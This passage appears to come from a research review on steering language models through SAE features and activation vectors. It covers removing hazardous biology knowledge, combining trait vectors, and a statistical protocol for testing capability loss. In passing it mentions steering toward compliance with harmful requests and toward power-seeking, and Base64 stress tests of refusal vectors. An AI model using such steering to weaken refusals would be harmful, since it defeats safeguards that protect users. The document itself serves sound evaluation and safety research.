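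3. Calculate the same share for each new input. If it is above the threshold, clamp all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

Suppose the threshold is 20% and a question has 50 tokens. If the selected features are active on 4 of them (8%), the model answers normally. If they are active on 15 (30%), the clamp edits all 50. So the method is harsher than Farrell's on hazardous questions and gentler on other questions.

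The test used Gemma 2 2B and only questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options. The first two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Method | Hazardous biology | MMLU, 305 questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 7.36 |
| RMU | 50.0 | 99.5 | 7.21 |
| Farrell's clamp | 59.2 | 99.0 | 7.33 |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6 | 99.3 | 7.78 |

For each method, the table shows the setting that removed the most hazardous knowledge while keeping MMLU accuracy at 99% or above. The MMLU scores are similar by design, and the methods differ in the first column. With guardrails, the model scored close to chance on hazardous biology and missed only two of the 305 MMLU questions.

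Part of the gain comes from choosing better features. At the same clamp strength, the new selection lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by 8% more on average than Farrell's, with similar MMLU accuracy. The rest comes from the classifier. With the same features, clamp strengths above 100 lowered MMLU accuracy when there was no classifier, but it stayed above 99% with the classifier.

The threshold also limits the total damage. If exam questions resemble the ordinary passages, about 5% of them trigger the clamp, so accuracy can't fall by much more than 5 points however strong the clamp is. This may be why strengths from 100 to 500 gave similar results. But the threshold doesn't weaken the clamp's effect on inputs that trigger it by mistake.

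Mistakes are most likely on harmless questions about topics close to the target, but the MMLU test uses the same four subjects as SAEBench, which don't include biology. For a second test, on cybersecurity, the researchers added biology but dropped computer science.

Another of their experiments does test related material. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter novels while keeping what it knew from a fan encyclopaedia about them. The score for the novels fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while the score for the encyclopaedia rose from 35.3 to 37.1. With two sets of BBC news articles, the score fell from 29.5 to 0.4 on the set to remove and from 26.8 to 25.7 on the set to keep. So a guardrail can separate closely related topics, at least when researchers can calibrate it on examples of what to keep.

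### Choosing directions by their effects

Many target effects, such as a friendlier tone, apply to every input, so a guardrail doesn't help. The direction then matters more.

Arad and colleagues select SAE features by their effect on the model's output rather than by the text that activates them. They amplify each candidate feature and discard it if the words it should promote don't become more likely. They didn't measure whether this filtering also reduces damage to unrelated abilities.

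A feature's label, which describes the text the feature is active on, may not match the effect of amplifying it. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature that is active on the names of months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Amplifying it makes Gemma 2 2B write the digits of years. Another feature is active on the word "say", and amplifying it increases the activity of a feature for "hello". Both effects make sense as predictions of what comes next, but a researcher who relied on the labels would steer towards the wrong thing.

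SAE-targeted steering learns the effects of many vectors and then builds a new vector. To measure a vector's effect, the method adds it at layer 12 and has the model write several hundred short texts. The method then runs those texts through the SAE and compares their average feature activations with those for unsteered text. Because the measurement uses finished text, it includes everything that later layers do to the vector.

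They repeat this for 50,000 vectors, setting the strength of each so that it raises the model's loss by 0.5. A linear map fitted to the results predicts the feature changes y from a vector x of length 1:

y ≈ xM + b

Here M is a matrix with one column for each SAE feature, and b contains the changes that occur whichever vector is used. To steer towards feature j, they combine two directions, each scaled to length 1:

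s = (column j of M) − (M times b)

The first direction increases the target feature, and the second counteracts the changes common to all steering.

The first direction accounts for side effects only indirectly, through the choice of strengths. Suppose direction A can reach a strength of 80 before the loss rises by 0.5, and raises the target feature by 4 at that point. Direction B can reach only 20 and raises the feature by 1. The two are equally effective per unit of strength, but A raises the feature four times as much for the same damage, so the map favours A.

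A more obvious approach is to solve for the vector that should change feature j and nothing else. It worked much worse. Chalnev and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how well the steered text covered one of nine topics and how coherent it was, converted both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplied them. At each method's best strength, the average scores on Gemma 2 2B were:

| Method | Score |
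|---|---|
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.36 |
| Steering vector from contrasting prompts | 0.22 |
| Decoder direction of the SAE feature | 0.13 |
| Solving for a change in feature j alone | 0.12 |

The advantage was smaller on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (0.34 against 0.25 for contrasting prompts), and contrasting prompts did better on four of the nine topics.

Chalnev and colleagues describe the coherence rating as a check on general capabilities, but it covers passages of only 32 tokens, and they ran no capability benchmark. Subtracting the common changes even raised the coherence rating above that of unsteered text. They suspect this may be an artefact, because the subtraction filled the text with proper nouns, which may raise the model's ratings.

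### Strength that varies by token

Most steering methods push every token equally hard. Heyman and Vandeputte compared this with a prompt's effect on the model's activations. They took a response that the model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and ran it through the model with and without the instruction. The difference in activations, which is the push the instruction gives each token, was large on some tokens and close to zero on others.

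They then trained a small replacement for the instruction:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + k) · z

The steering vector z and overall strength α are the same for every token, but the middle term depends on the token's activation h. A token gets no push if w·h + k is −0.4, and a push of 1.5α if it is 1.5. Training adjusts w, k and z to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. Another version trains them to make the prompted response more likely. Judge models rate whether each response shows the trait and is coherent, so that training can leave out failed prompts.

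Heyman and Vandeputte report that this method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when only highly coherent responses counted. It also compared favourably with prompting on two of them. These comparisons measure steering success and coherence, so they don't show whether the method preserves the model's arithmetic or factual knowledge. Skipping most tokens should disturb unrelated text less, but only if the method skips the right ones. The formula also assumes that an instruction acts along a single direction, which Heyman and Vandeputte say is not true of every instruction.

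### Why adding vectors can overshoot or undershoot

Suppose v₁ = (1, 0) is the vector for one trait and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) is the vector for another. Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. The table shows how far different combinations move the activation along each vector.

| Combination | Total movement | Along v₁ | Along v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ alone | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| v₁ + v₂ | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
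| v₁ − v₂ | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| v₁ + (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.625·v₁ + 0.625·v₂ | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Adding both vectors overshoots, because each also pushes along the other. Raising one trait while lowering the other undershoots for the same reason. The fourth row replaces v₂ with (0, 1), which is the part of v₂ perpendicular to v₁, rescaled to length 1. This restores the movement along v₁ to 1.0, but the movement along the original v₂ is still too high, at 1.4. Altering v₁ instead would have reversed the two results. In the last row, lowering both strengths gives 1.0 along each vector without changing either direction.

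Steering too strongly can also weaken the trait it is meant to strengthen. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, a power-seeking vector had its greatest effect at about half the usual strength, and less beyond that. Adding an overlapping vector can push the combined strength past the most effective level, even when each vector's strength is suitable on its own.

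Vectors also differ in length. At layer 7 of Llama 3.2 3B, the longest trait vector in *ORBIT* was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If researchers add such vectors without rescaling them, the longest dominates the result.

### Addition, rotation or fixed levels?

The three 2026 studies used vectors with very different amounts of overlap, which explains much of their disagreement. The September study is *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026).

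| Study | Traits | Cosines | Method | Test of general capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ORBIT* (June) | Tones and personality traits | −0.45 to 0.46 among tones | Joint rotation | Six short benchmarks |
| Kang and colleagues (September) | Language, compliance with harmful requests, conciseness | Close to 0 | Addition, with a layer and strength for each trait | None |
| Ogasawara and colleagues (October) | Power-seeking, wealth-seeking and others | 0.03 to 0.87 | Setting each trait to a chosen level | None |

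Kang and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, chose a good setting for each, and kept those settings when they combined the vectors. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they added the language vector at layer 6 with strength 4, and the other two at layer 14 with strength 6. They scored each answer for the traits and for relevance.

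Combining language and compliance beat prompting on average in all four models, as did combining all three traits. Combining language and conciseness generally did worse than prompting. Part of this pattern probably comes from the prompting baseline, since models often refuse when a prompt tells them to answer a harmful request but readily give short answers in German when asked.

Kang and colleagues attribute the weaker result for language and conciseness to a slight overlap between the two vectors. But the overlap appears mainly at late layers, and they added these vectors at early and middle layers. Their results show that addition can work when vectors barely overlap, but they didn't test vectors that overlap more.

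*ORBIT* argues that choosing a good layer doesn't remove interference, because it only determines which pattern of overlap applies. It proposes rotating the activation instead. For each token, the method checks whether the activation points against any of the desired traits. If so, it turns the part of the activation that lies in the traits' shared subspace towards a weighted mix of those traits. The length of that part and everything outside the subspace stay the same.

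Rotation keeps activations from growing, but the edit can still be large. With v₁ and v₂ from the example, suppose the part of the activation in the subspace is (−3, −4). Its readings are −3 along v₁ and −5 along v₂, so the target mix is 3v₁ + 5v₂ = (6, 4). Rotating (−3, −4) to point that way gives about (4.2, 2.8). The length is still 5, but the activation has moved by almost 10.

Rotation raised the average trait rating from 1.8 to 4.0 out of 10 on pairs of personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B, while addition raised it to 2.5. Coherence was about the same, at 89 and 88 out of 100. Rotation's advantage was less consistent for tones such as casual or expert. With three tones at once, addition scored slightly higher than rotation in two of the three models.

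This doesn't directly contradict Kang and colleagues, who gave each trait its own layer and strength, whereas the *ORBIT* experiments added all the vectors at a single layer. Nobody has yet compared Kang and colleagues' version of addition with rotation on the same overlapping traits.

*ORBIT* is also the only one of the three with capability results. These are the scores for Qwen 2.5 7B in percent on four of the six benchmarks:

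| Traits steered | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 69 | 85 | 68 |
| One | 65 | 69 | 85 | 68 |
| Two | 66 | 65 | 85 | 71 |
| Three | 65 | 65 | 85 | 70 |

The GSM8K result is the most reassuring, because the method edits only the tokens of the response and GSM8K requires long answers. The other tests are less demanding. All six are shortened versions, so they could miss a loss of a few points. More importantly, the researchers didn't run them with plain addition, so the results can't show that rotation preserves ability better than addition does. Rotation can also break a model's output. Doubling the method's optional extra push in the Qwen model cut average coherence from 82 to 57.

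Ogasawara and colleagues first limited each vector's steering strength to the range where increasing it produced more of the trait. They then set each activation to a chosen level along the vector, as in the second kind of clamping described earlier, instead of adding a fixed amount.

When two vectors overlap, setting the level along one changes the level along the other. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), an activation that starts at (0, 0) moves to (1, 0) when the level along v₁ is set to 1. Its level along v₂ is now 0.6, so raising that to 1 requires adding 0.4·v₂. This moves the activation to (1.24, 0.32) and raises the level along v₁ to 1.24. Setting the levels in the other order would give a different result. Writing the activation as z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ plus a remainder, and setting z₁ and z₂ directly, avoids this dependence on order.

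They call this orthogonalisation, but it doesn't make the original vectors perpendicular. Raising z₁ by 1 still adds v₁, as plain addition does. The new coordinates matter only because the method sets levels instead of adding fixed amounts.

To measure interference, the researchers varied the strength of a second trait and calculated how much the first trait's score changed. The table gives the average standard deviation of that score for strongly overlapping pairs of traits, and lower values mean less interference.

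| Method | Interference |
|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.51 |
| Setting levels in turn, measured trait first | 0.98 |
| Setting levels in turn, measured trait second | 0.36 |
| Setting both in the new coordinates | 0.83 |

Most of the improvement comes from setting levels. The new coordinates remove the dependence on order, but they leave more than half of the interference that plain addition causes. The remaining interference harms both traits moderately, instead of harming one a lot and the other a little.

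In a test with warmth and sycophancy, steering against sycophancy alone lowered the warmth score from 61.5% to 26.5%. Adding a warmth vector raised it only to 30%, while setting the levels of both traits raised it to 43% with the same sycophancy score. Even then, the model lost almost a third of its warmth. Some of this loss may be an unavoidable result of reducing sycophancy, because flattery often sounds warm.

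### Why perpendicular vectors can still interfere

Adding a vector to a layer's activations doesn't change their component along a perpendicular direction. But later layers can make the effects of two perpendicular edits depend on each other. For example, if a later feature has a threshold, two edits that are each too weak to activate it may activate it together.

Rescaling between layers has a similar effect. If an activation has length 10 and we add a perpendicular vector of the same length, the total length is 14.1, and the added vector's length is 71% of that. Adding a second vector of length 10, perpendicular to both, increases the total to 17.3 and reduces the first vector's share to 58%. After the model rescales the activation to a standard length, the first vector is about 18% weaker than it would have been without the second. Rotation avoids this particular problem because it doesn't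 lengthen the activation.

Vectors that are perpendicular at one layer may not be at another. *ORBIT* found pairs of tone vectors that were nearly perpendicular at some layers and strongly opposed at others. Edits also interact when each trait has its own layer, as in Ma and colleagues' MMLU-Pro experiment, because the earlier edit changes the activations that the later one acts on.

Ogasawara and colleagues have direct evidence of such interference. Their vectors for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness have a cosine of only 0.03, yet with plain addition, varying one trait still changed the score for the other, with standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.32. Setting the levels instead reduced these to 0.22 and 0.10. Overlap therefore seems to explain much of the interference, but not all of it. Some of the rest may be general damage, because the experiment used strengths up to twice the range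 the researchers had identified as useful.

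## How should a multi-feature intervention be tested?

A sound test intervenes on each feature alone and on all of them together, on the same questions and at strengths fixed beforehand. It also sets a limit on the acceptable loss before anyone sees a result. None of the experiments described so far does all of this, so the protocol below combines steps researchers already use with steps inferred from what their results left unclear.

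### Fix the intervention first

Researchers should choose the features, layers, strengths and tokens before running any test. A strength chosen on the test questions scores well partly by chance, and many of the settings Raj chose this way failed on new questions. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) choose a steering vector's strength on separate calibration questions and keep it for every test. Ma and colleagues took their 16 MMLU-Pro features and strengths from the published CorrSteer results.

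If the full set breaks the model, turning every feature down a little may be sensible. This creates a new intervention, so each feature needs to be tested alone again at its lower strength.

It is less clear how to choose the strength. Ding and colleagues pick the one with the largest target effect. For a combination, the lowest strength that achieves an adequate target effect is probably safer, because test scores tend to stay level and then fall steeply as strength increases. Several features, each set just below the strength at which scores fall, could together cause that fall. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares the two rules.

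### Choose the tests and the largest acceptable loss

The capability tests should include one with short answers, such as MMLU, and one with long answers, such as GSM8K, because steering can halve a model's GSM8K score while lowering its MMLU score by a few points. Researchers also need to test behaviours close to the target and how the model handles harmful and harmless requests. The limit on changes in safety scores should apply to improvements as well as declines, since an unplanned improvement is also a side effect.

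Each benchmark needs its own limit on how far the score may fall. Ding and colleagues instead allow an average loss of 2 percentage points across four benchmarks. One of their steering vectors for refusal passed in Qwen 2.5 7B with an average loss of 1.75 points, although the score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, fell by 4 points.

The limit on side effects should depend on what the model is for. A 3-point drop in arithmetic scores may not matter in a tool that drafts letters, but it would in one that checks invoices. Experiments can't determine this limit, and a researcher who sets it after seeing the results can always choose one that the intervention passes.

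### Which runs are needed?

Runs with no steering, with each feature steered alone and with the full set steered together are enough to calculate the additive prediction and the interaction. The other runs help explain the result or check the test itself.

One check is to run the unsteered model twice. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) repeated the same command with Llama 3.1 8B and found that 1.31% of answers changed between right and wrong. On a different type of processor, 2.73% did. Rounding errors cause these changes, and accuracy changed by only 0.02 and 0.14 points. All runs should therefore use the same hardware and software, and a change in 1% or 2% of answers isn't evidence of damage.

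The opposite check is to run the test on an intervention known to do harm. If the test misses that harm, it can't show that other interventions are safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method that used both kinds of check to evaluate faster ways of running a model.

| Run | Purpose | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model, twice | Baseline and natural flip rate | Kübler and colleagues |
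| Each feature alone | Additive prediction | Most single-feature studies |
| Full set | Joint loss | Most multi-feature studies |
| Full set minus each feature in turn | Loss each feature adds in company | *Steering grids*, with three features |
| Random directions, same total size as the full set | Effect of size alone | *Steering grids* |
| One feature at the full set's total size | Effect of size along a direction the model uses | *Steering grids* |
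| Prompt asking for the same behaviour | Damage without steering | Sprejer and colleagues |
| Intervention known to do damage | Sensitivity of the test | *A Calibrated Instrument* |

Leaving out one feature at a time can reveal interactions that are missed by testing each feature alone. Suppose intervening on feature A alone lowers the score by 1 point, but leaving A out of the full set reduces the loss by 6 points. The other 5 points come from interactions between A and the rest. If two features can substitute for each other, intervening on either one alone will look harmless, and leaving either one out of the full set will recover much of the loss.

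The random directions must match the length of the combined edit, not that of one feature, and must be applied to the same tokens. Several are needed because any one may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless. Random directions are still a weak control, because they often do less damage than SAE feature edits of the same size, as in the steering-grid experiments. Groups of SAE features matched for size and activity are a stricter control.

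All runs should also measure the target effect, to distinguish damage that cancels from interventions that partly undo each other.

### Testing combinations

Four features have 2⁴ = 16 combinations: no features, four singles, six pairs, four triples and the full set. The table already includes ten of these, all but the six pairs, because leaving one feature out of four gives a triple. Adding the pairs completes a full factorial design, which tests every combination.

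In a factorial design, each run is used in several comparisons. A researcher can estimate the interaction between A and B four times: with neither C nor D, with C alone, with D alone, and with both. If the errors in the runs are independent, the average of the four estimates has half the standard error of a single estimate. But the average can hide an interaction that depends on the other features. For example, if the interaction between A and B is −8 points when C and D are both present and zero in the other three cases, the average is −2 points.

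With 16 features there are 65,536 combinations. At 1,400 questions each, testing them all would take about 92 million answers, compared with 1.4 million for the random sample that Ma and colleagues used. Fitting a pairwise model takes at least a couple of hundred combinations. Researchers should deliberately add the single-feature runs and the run with all 16 features, since a random sample rarely includes them.

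A fractional factorial design tests a systematically chosen subset of the combinations. For four features, A to D, one such design tests only the eight of 16 combinations with an even number of features on: none, the six pairs and all four. The smaller number of runs makes some effects impossible to separate. In these runs, A and B match (both on or both off) exactly when C and D match, so the data give only the sum of the A–B and C–D interactions. If that sum is −6 points, either interaction could be responsible. If one is −6 and the other is +6, they cancel and the design misses both. The same problem affects A–C with B–D, and A–D with B–C. Each feature's average effect is also mixed with the three-way interaction of the other three.

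These eight runs don't include any feature steered alone, so they don't provide the data needed for the additive prediction. The other eight include each feature alone and every set of three, but not the unsteered model or all four features together. With only four features, saving eight runs doesn't justify leaving out either half.

A fractional design may be worth using with 16 features. A well-chosen set of 256 combinations can separate the 16 single effects and all 120 pairwise interactions, provided that interactions among three or more features are negligible. It also estimates these effects more evenly than random sampling does. The condition number, a common measure of unevenness, is 1 for such a design, while its median was 41 for the random sets of 256 combinations in Ma and colleagues' removal experiments. If interactions among three or more features are not negligible, though,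 they distort the estimates for particular pairs in a fractional design, whereas random sampling spreads them as noise over all the estimates. This option comes from general experimental statistics, as none of the steering studies described here used a fractional design.

### How large are the error bars?

If a model answers a share p of N independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

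√( p(1 − p)/N )

A difference combines two scores, and an interaction between two features combines four. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be √2 times that of a single score for a difference and twice that of a single score for an interaction. The table shows these standard errors in percentage points for an accuracy of 70%. The first row uses the number of questions in the Auto Steer experiments, and the second uses the full MMLU test.

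| Questions | One score | Difference | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 14,042 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction. So with 171 questions, an apparent interaction of 13 points could be due to chance.

More features make this worse. For four features, the interaction is

full set − (A + B + C + D) + 3 × unsteered

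where each term is a score. Any error in the unsteered score counts three times, and the standard error is √14, or about 3.7, times that of one score. That is 13 points with 171 questions and 1.4 with the full MMLU test.

Fortunately, the runs aren't independent if they all use the same questions. A question that is easy for the unsteered model is usually easy for the steered one too, so much of the error cancels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each question first and the standard error from those differences. When there is no real change in accuracy, Kübler and colleagues show that the standard error of the difference is simply

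√( flip rate/N )

If 10% of answers flip, it is 2.4 points with 171 questions and 0.27 with 14,042, about half of the values in the table.

The same idea works for an interaction, although neither paper covers this case. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and calculate for each question

d = both − A − B + neither

If the model answers a question correctly with no intervention and with either feature alone, but not with both, then d for that question is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The interaction is the average of d over all N questions, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √N. If d is 1 on 7.5% of the questions, −1 on another 7.5%, and 0 on the rest, the standard error with 171 questions is 3.0 points instead of 7.0. Detecting a real interaction of 3 points 80% of the time would then require about 1,300 questions instead of 7,300.

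Error bars can be too narrow for several reasons. Questions about the same passage aren't independent, and Miller found that allowing for this roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the model answers each question several times, the researcher should average the scores for those answers and count the question once. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small.

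Having the model answer each question several times makes the score less noisy when the model samples its words at random, as it often does on long problems. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two answers per question instead of one reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. Miller advises against making the sampling less random just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. When the answer is a single token, testers can score the probability the model assigns to the correct option instead of sampling an answer.

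Researchers can also save effort by dropping questions whose results don't change across repeated runs. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness, and 5,604 of the 12,032 questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions included 86–89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Steering might flip results on different questions, so this shortcut needs checking on steered models first. Dropping questions also inflates the accuracy loss in percentage points unless the denominator still includes them.

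### Several tests at once

A full factorial design with four features gives 15 comparisons with the unsteered model. Even if steering had no effect, there would be a 54% chance of at least one comparison looking significant at the 5% level, assuming the comparisons were independent. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, proposes a single statistical model for all the runs, which accounts for differences between questions, and a correction for the number of comparisons. The method was developed for comparing different language models, but it should work equally well for steering runs.

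Pooling benchmarks into one large test can hide a loss that affects only some of them. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed Llama 3.1 8B on six benchmarks. The loss was not significant in the pooled test (p = 0.21), but it was in a test based on the largest drop in any one benchmark (p = 0.01). Steering often damages some abilities much more than others, so a test based on the largest drop is the better choice here.

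### Why "no significant drop" doesn't mean "no drop"

Suppose steering breaks 12 answers out of 171 and repairs 5, a loss of 4.1 points. If broken and repaired answers were equally likely, 12 or more of the 17 would be broken about 7% of the time, so the drop isn't significant by the usual 5% standard. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 8.8, so the test hasn't shown that the model is unharmed. A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant drop.

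An equivalence test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The researcher sets the largest acceptable loss in advance and accepts the intervention only if the data rule out a larger one. In practice, this means that

measured loss + 1.645 × standard error

must be below the limit. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of accepting an intervention whose true loss is at the limit. With a limit of 2 points, the example fails by a wide margin. An intervention that does no harm but flips 10% of answers would pass 80% of the time with about 1,550 questions. With a limit of 1 point, that takes about 6,200.

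A statistically significant drop in accuracy can also be small enough to accept. Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B with part of its working memory stored in 8-bit numbers. Over 20,282 questions, accuracy fell by a statistically significant 0.29 points, with a standard error of 0.14. The upper limit on the drop is about 0.5 points, so the model would pass a test that allows a drop of up to 1 point.

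To claim that two features don't interact, a researcher has to rule out both compounding and cancelling, so the 90% confidence interval for the interaction must lie entirely between a negative limit and a positive one. This method, called equivalence testing, is established in other fields, and *A Calibrated Instrument* uses it for language models, but the steering studies described here don't apply it to interactions.

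If an intervention has to pass several tests, each test needs more questions than it would on its own. A harmless intervention with an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests has only a 26% chance of passing all six.

### Guessing and the choice of scale

A multiple-choice test can make compounding damage look as if it cancels. Suppose a model scores 70% on a four-option test, 40% after an intervention on feature A, and 45% after one on feature B. Adding the two losses predicts a joint score of 15%, but random guessing scores about 25%. If the joint score is 26%, the interaction is +11 points, and the damage seems to cancel even though the two interventions together have removed almost all of the model's above-chance accuracy.

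This is clearer after correcting for guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, the scores above mean that the model knows 60% of the answers without steering, 20% with A, 27% with B and 1% with both. Steering with A therefore preserves a third of the answers the model knew, and steering with B preserves four ninths. If the two effects were independent, steering with both would preserve 15% of those answers, for a score of about 32%. The measured score is 26%, so by this standard the two features together do more damage than independent effects would.

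The simplest precaution is to choose strengths at which the additive prediction is well above chance. A correction for guessing depends on how the model guesses, and a steered model may always pick option C instead of guessing at random.

The choice of scale can matter even far from the floor. The log-odds of a score p are

log( p/(1 − p) )

In log-odds, a fall from 99% to 98% is much larger than a fall from 51% to 50%. Suppose a model scores 90% without steering, 80% when steered with either of two features alone, and 68% with both. In percentage points, the additive prediction is 70%. The measured score is 2 points below that, so the damage compounds. In log-odds, the unsteered score is 2.20 and each feature lowers it by 0.81, so the additive prediction is 0.58, or 64%. The measured 68% is above that, so the damage partly cancels on this scale.

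Percentage points and log-odds are both valid scales for measuring the damage from an intervention. Percentage points show how many more wrong answers a user will get. Log-odds are closer to the model's internal scores, so they suit a question about whether two features interfere with each other. Researchers should choose the main scale in advance and report both. If the interaction is positive on one scale and negative on the other, they can't claim that the damage compounds or cancels without naming the scale.

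### FaithSteer-BENCH

Ding and colleagues come closest to a published version of the single-intervention part of this protocol. They test steering vectors for eight behaviours, such as refusal and hallucination, with two-option questions. Each vector has to pass three "gates" at one fixed strength:

- **Control:** the average probability of the target answer must be at least 70% and at least 15 points higher than without steering. Accuracy on the target must rise by at least 5 points, and the effect must not vary too much between questions.
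- **Capability:** average accuracy on four benchmarks may fall by at most 2 points.
- **Robustness:** the model must keep at least 80% of its target probability in the worst of six stress tests. These include an added role, a translation into Chinese, and questions written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

The table gives the results for refusal with two kinds of vector. One is the difference between the averages of two sets of activations, and the other comes from a classifier trained to separate those sets. The first two columns of results are in percentage points.

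| Model | Vector | Target probability | Capability | Target probability kept, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Difference | +12 | +1.5 | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Classifier | +12 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Difference | +8 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Classifier | +8 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference | +4 | −1.8 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Classifier | +3 | −7.3 | 75% |
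| Gemma 7B | Difference | +16 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | Classifier | +22 | −5.3 | 72% |

All eight combinations of model and vector failed the control gate. The difference vector passed the capability gate in all four models, while the classifier vector passed it in none. Only the difference vector in Gemma passed the robustness gate.

That one pass is probably an artefact of the vector's smaller initial effect in Gemma. With two options, a model that ignores the question gives the target answer a probability of about 50%, and under Base64 all eight combinations were close to that, between 46% and 51%. In Gemma, the difference vector had reached only 58% on normal questions, so a fall to 48% counts as keeping 83% of the original probability. In Llama 2 7B, the same vector had reached 77%, so a fall to 51% counts as keeping only 66%. A comparison with the unsteered model under the same stress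 would avoid this problem, and would also show whether these models can read Base64 at all.

The control gate's strictness makes failures hard to interpret. The classifier vector in Gemma raised accuracy on the target from 32% to 74% but still failed the gate, because the average probability reached only 64% and varied too much.

The limit of 2 points on capability is small compared with the noise. The same unsteered Llama 2 13B scores between 44% and 47% on OpenBookQA, a test of school science, in the results for different behaviours. Ding and colleagues give no standard errors. GLUE scores may also be too close to chance to show damage. The unsteered Llama 2 7B scored only 32% on GLUE, which is probably no better than guessing. Averaged over the eight behaviours, a third kind of vector lowered this model's scores on three other benchmarks by 14 to 20 points but raised its GLUE score by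 4.

The benchmark fixes the strength first and requires all three properties at once, and both practices are worth copying. It doesn't test combinations of vectors, so it provides no additive prediction and no measure of interaction.

### A worked plan for four features

Suppose a researcher wants to amplify four refusal features, A to D, in a model that scores 70% on MMLU. The numbers below are invented, but the plan follows the steps above.

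1. **Write down the limits.** Refusals of harmful requests must rise by at least 15 points. MMLU accuracy may fall by at most 2 points, GSM8K accuracy by at most 4, and refusals of harmless requests may change by at most 3 in either direction.
2. **Fix the strengths** on separate prompts. Divide the MMLU test into two halves of 7,021 questions and put one aside.
3. **Check the test.** Run the unsteered model twice, and once with an intervention known to do damage. If the test misses the damage, repair it before going on.
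4. **Run the full set** on 2,000 MMLU questions for an early look, then on the remaining questions and the other tests.
5. **Run the other 14 combinations**, then the prompt, 20 random directions of the same total size, and one feature at that size.

Testing the 16 combinations requires about 112,000 short MMLU answers and 21,000 GSM8K solutions. If a fifth of the 1,319 GSM8K answers flip between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is about 1.2 points. A harmless intervention then has a 95% chance of passing if the limit on lost accuracy is 4 points. With a limit of 2 points, an 80% chance of passing would require about 3,100 problems, more than GSM8K's test set contains.

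Suppose the full set lowers the MMLU score by 5.0 points. These are the losses for each feature:

| Feature | Loss when used alone | Loss it adds to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The single losses add up to 1.4 points but the combined loss is 5.0, so the interaction is −3.6 points. B and D each cause the same loss in combination as alone, which suggests that the interaction is between A and C. A run with only those two confirms it, with a loss of 4.1 points when their single losses add up to 0.5. All four features would have passed if they had only been tested one at a time.

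The researcher has to set the stopping rule before the first run, because checking repeatedly and stopping when the results look good will let through too many harmful interventions. At the early look, the researcher rejects the set if the loss exceeds 2 points with 99% confidence, and otherwise continues the test, however good the result. If 10% of answers flip, rejection requires a measured loss of about 3.6 points, so this set would probably fail at the early look. The remaining runs would then be used only to find the cause.

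If the set isn't rejected at the early look, the researcher accepts it at the end only if it achieves the target effect and the data rule out an excessive change on every test. If the result is unclear, the set doesn't pass, and the researcher doesn't keep adding questions until it does.

Leaving out A would reduce the loss to 1.1 points, but B, C and D together are a new intervention, chosen because it did well on these questions. The researcher must repeat the equivalence test on the reserved MMLU questions, new mathematics problems and new requests. If the loss is again 1.1 points, the upper limit is about 1.7 and the set passes on MMLU. The researcher can revise the set only once, because each further set tried on the same reserved questions has another chance to pass by luck.
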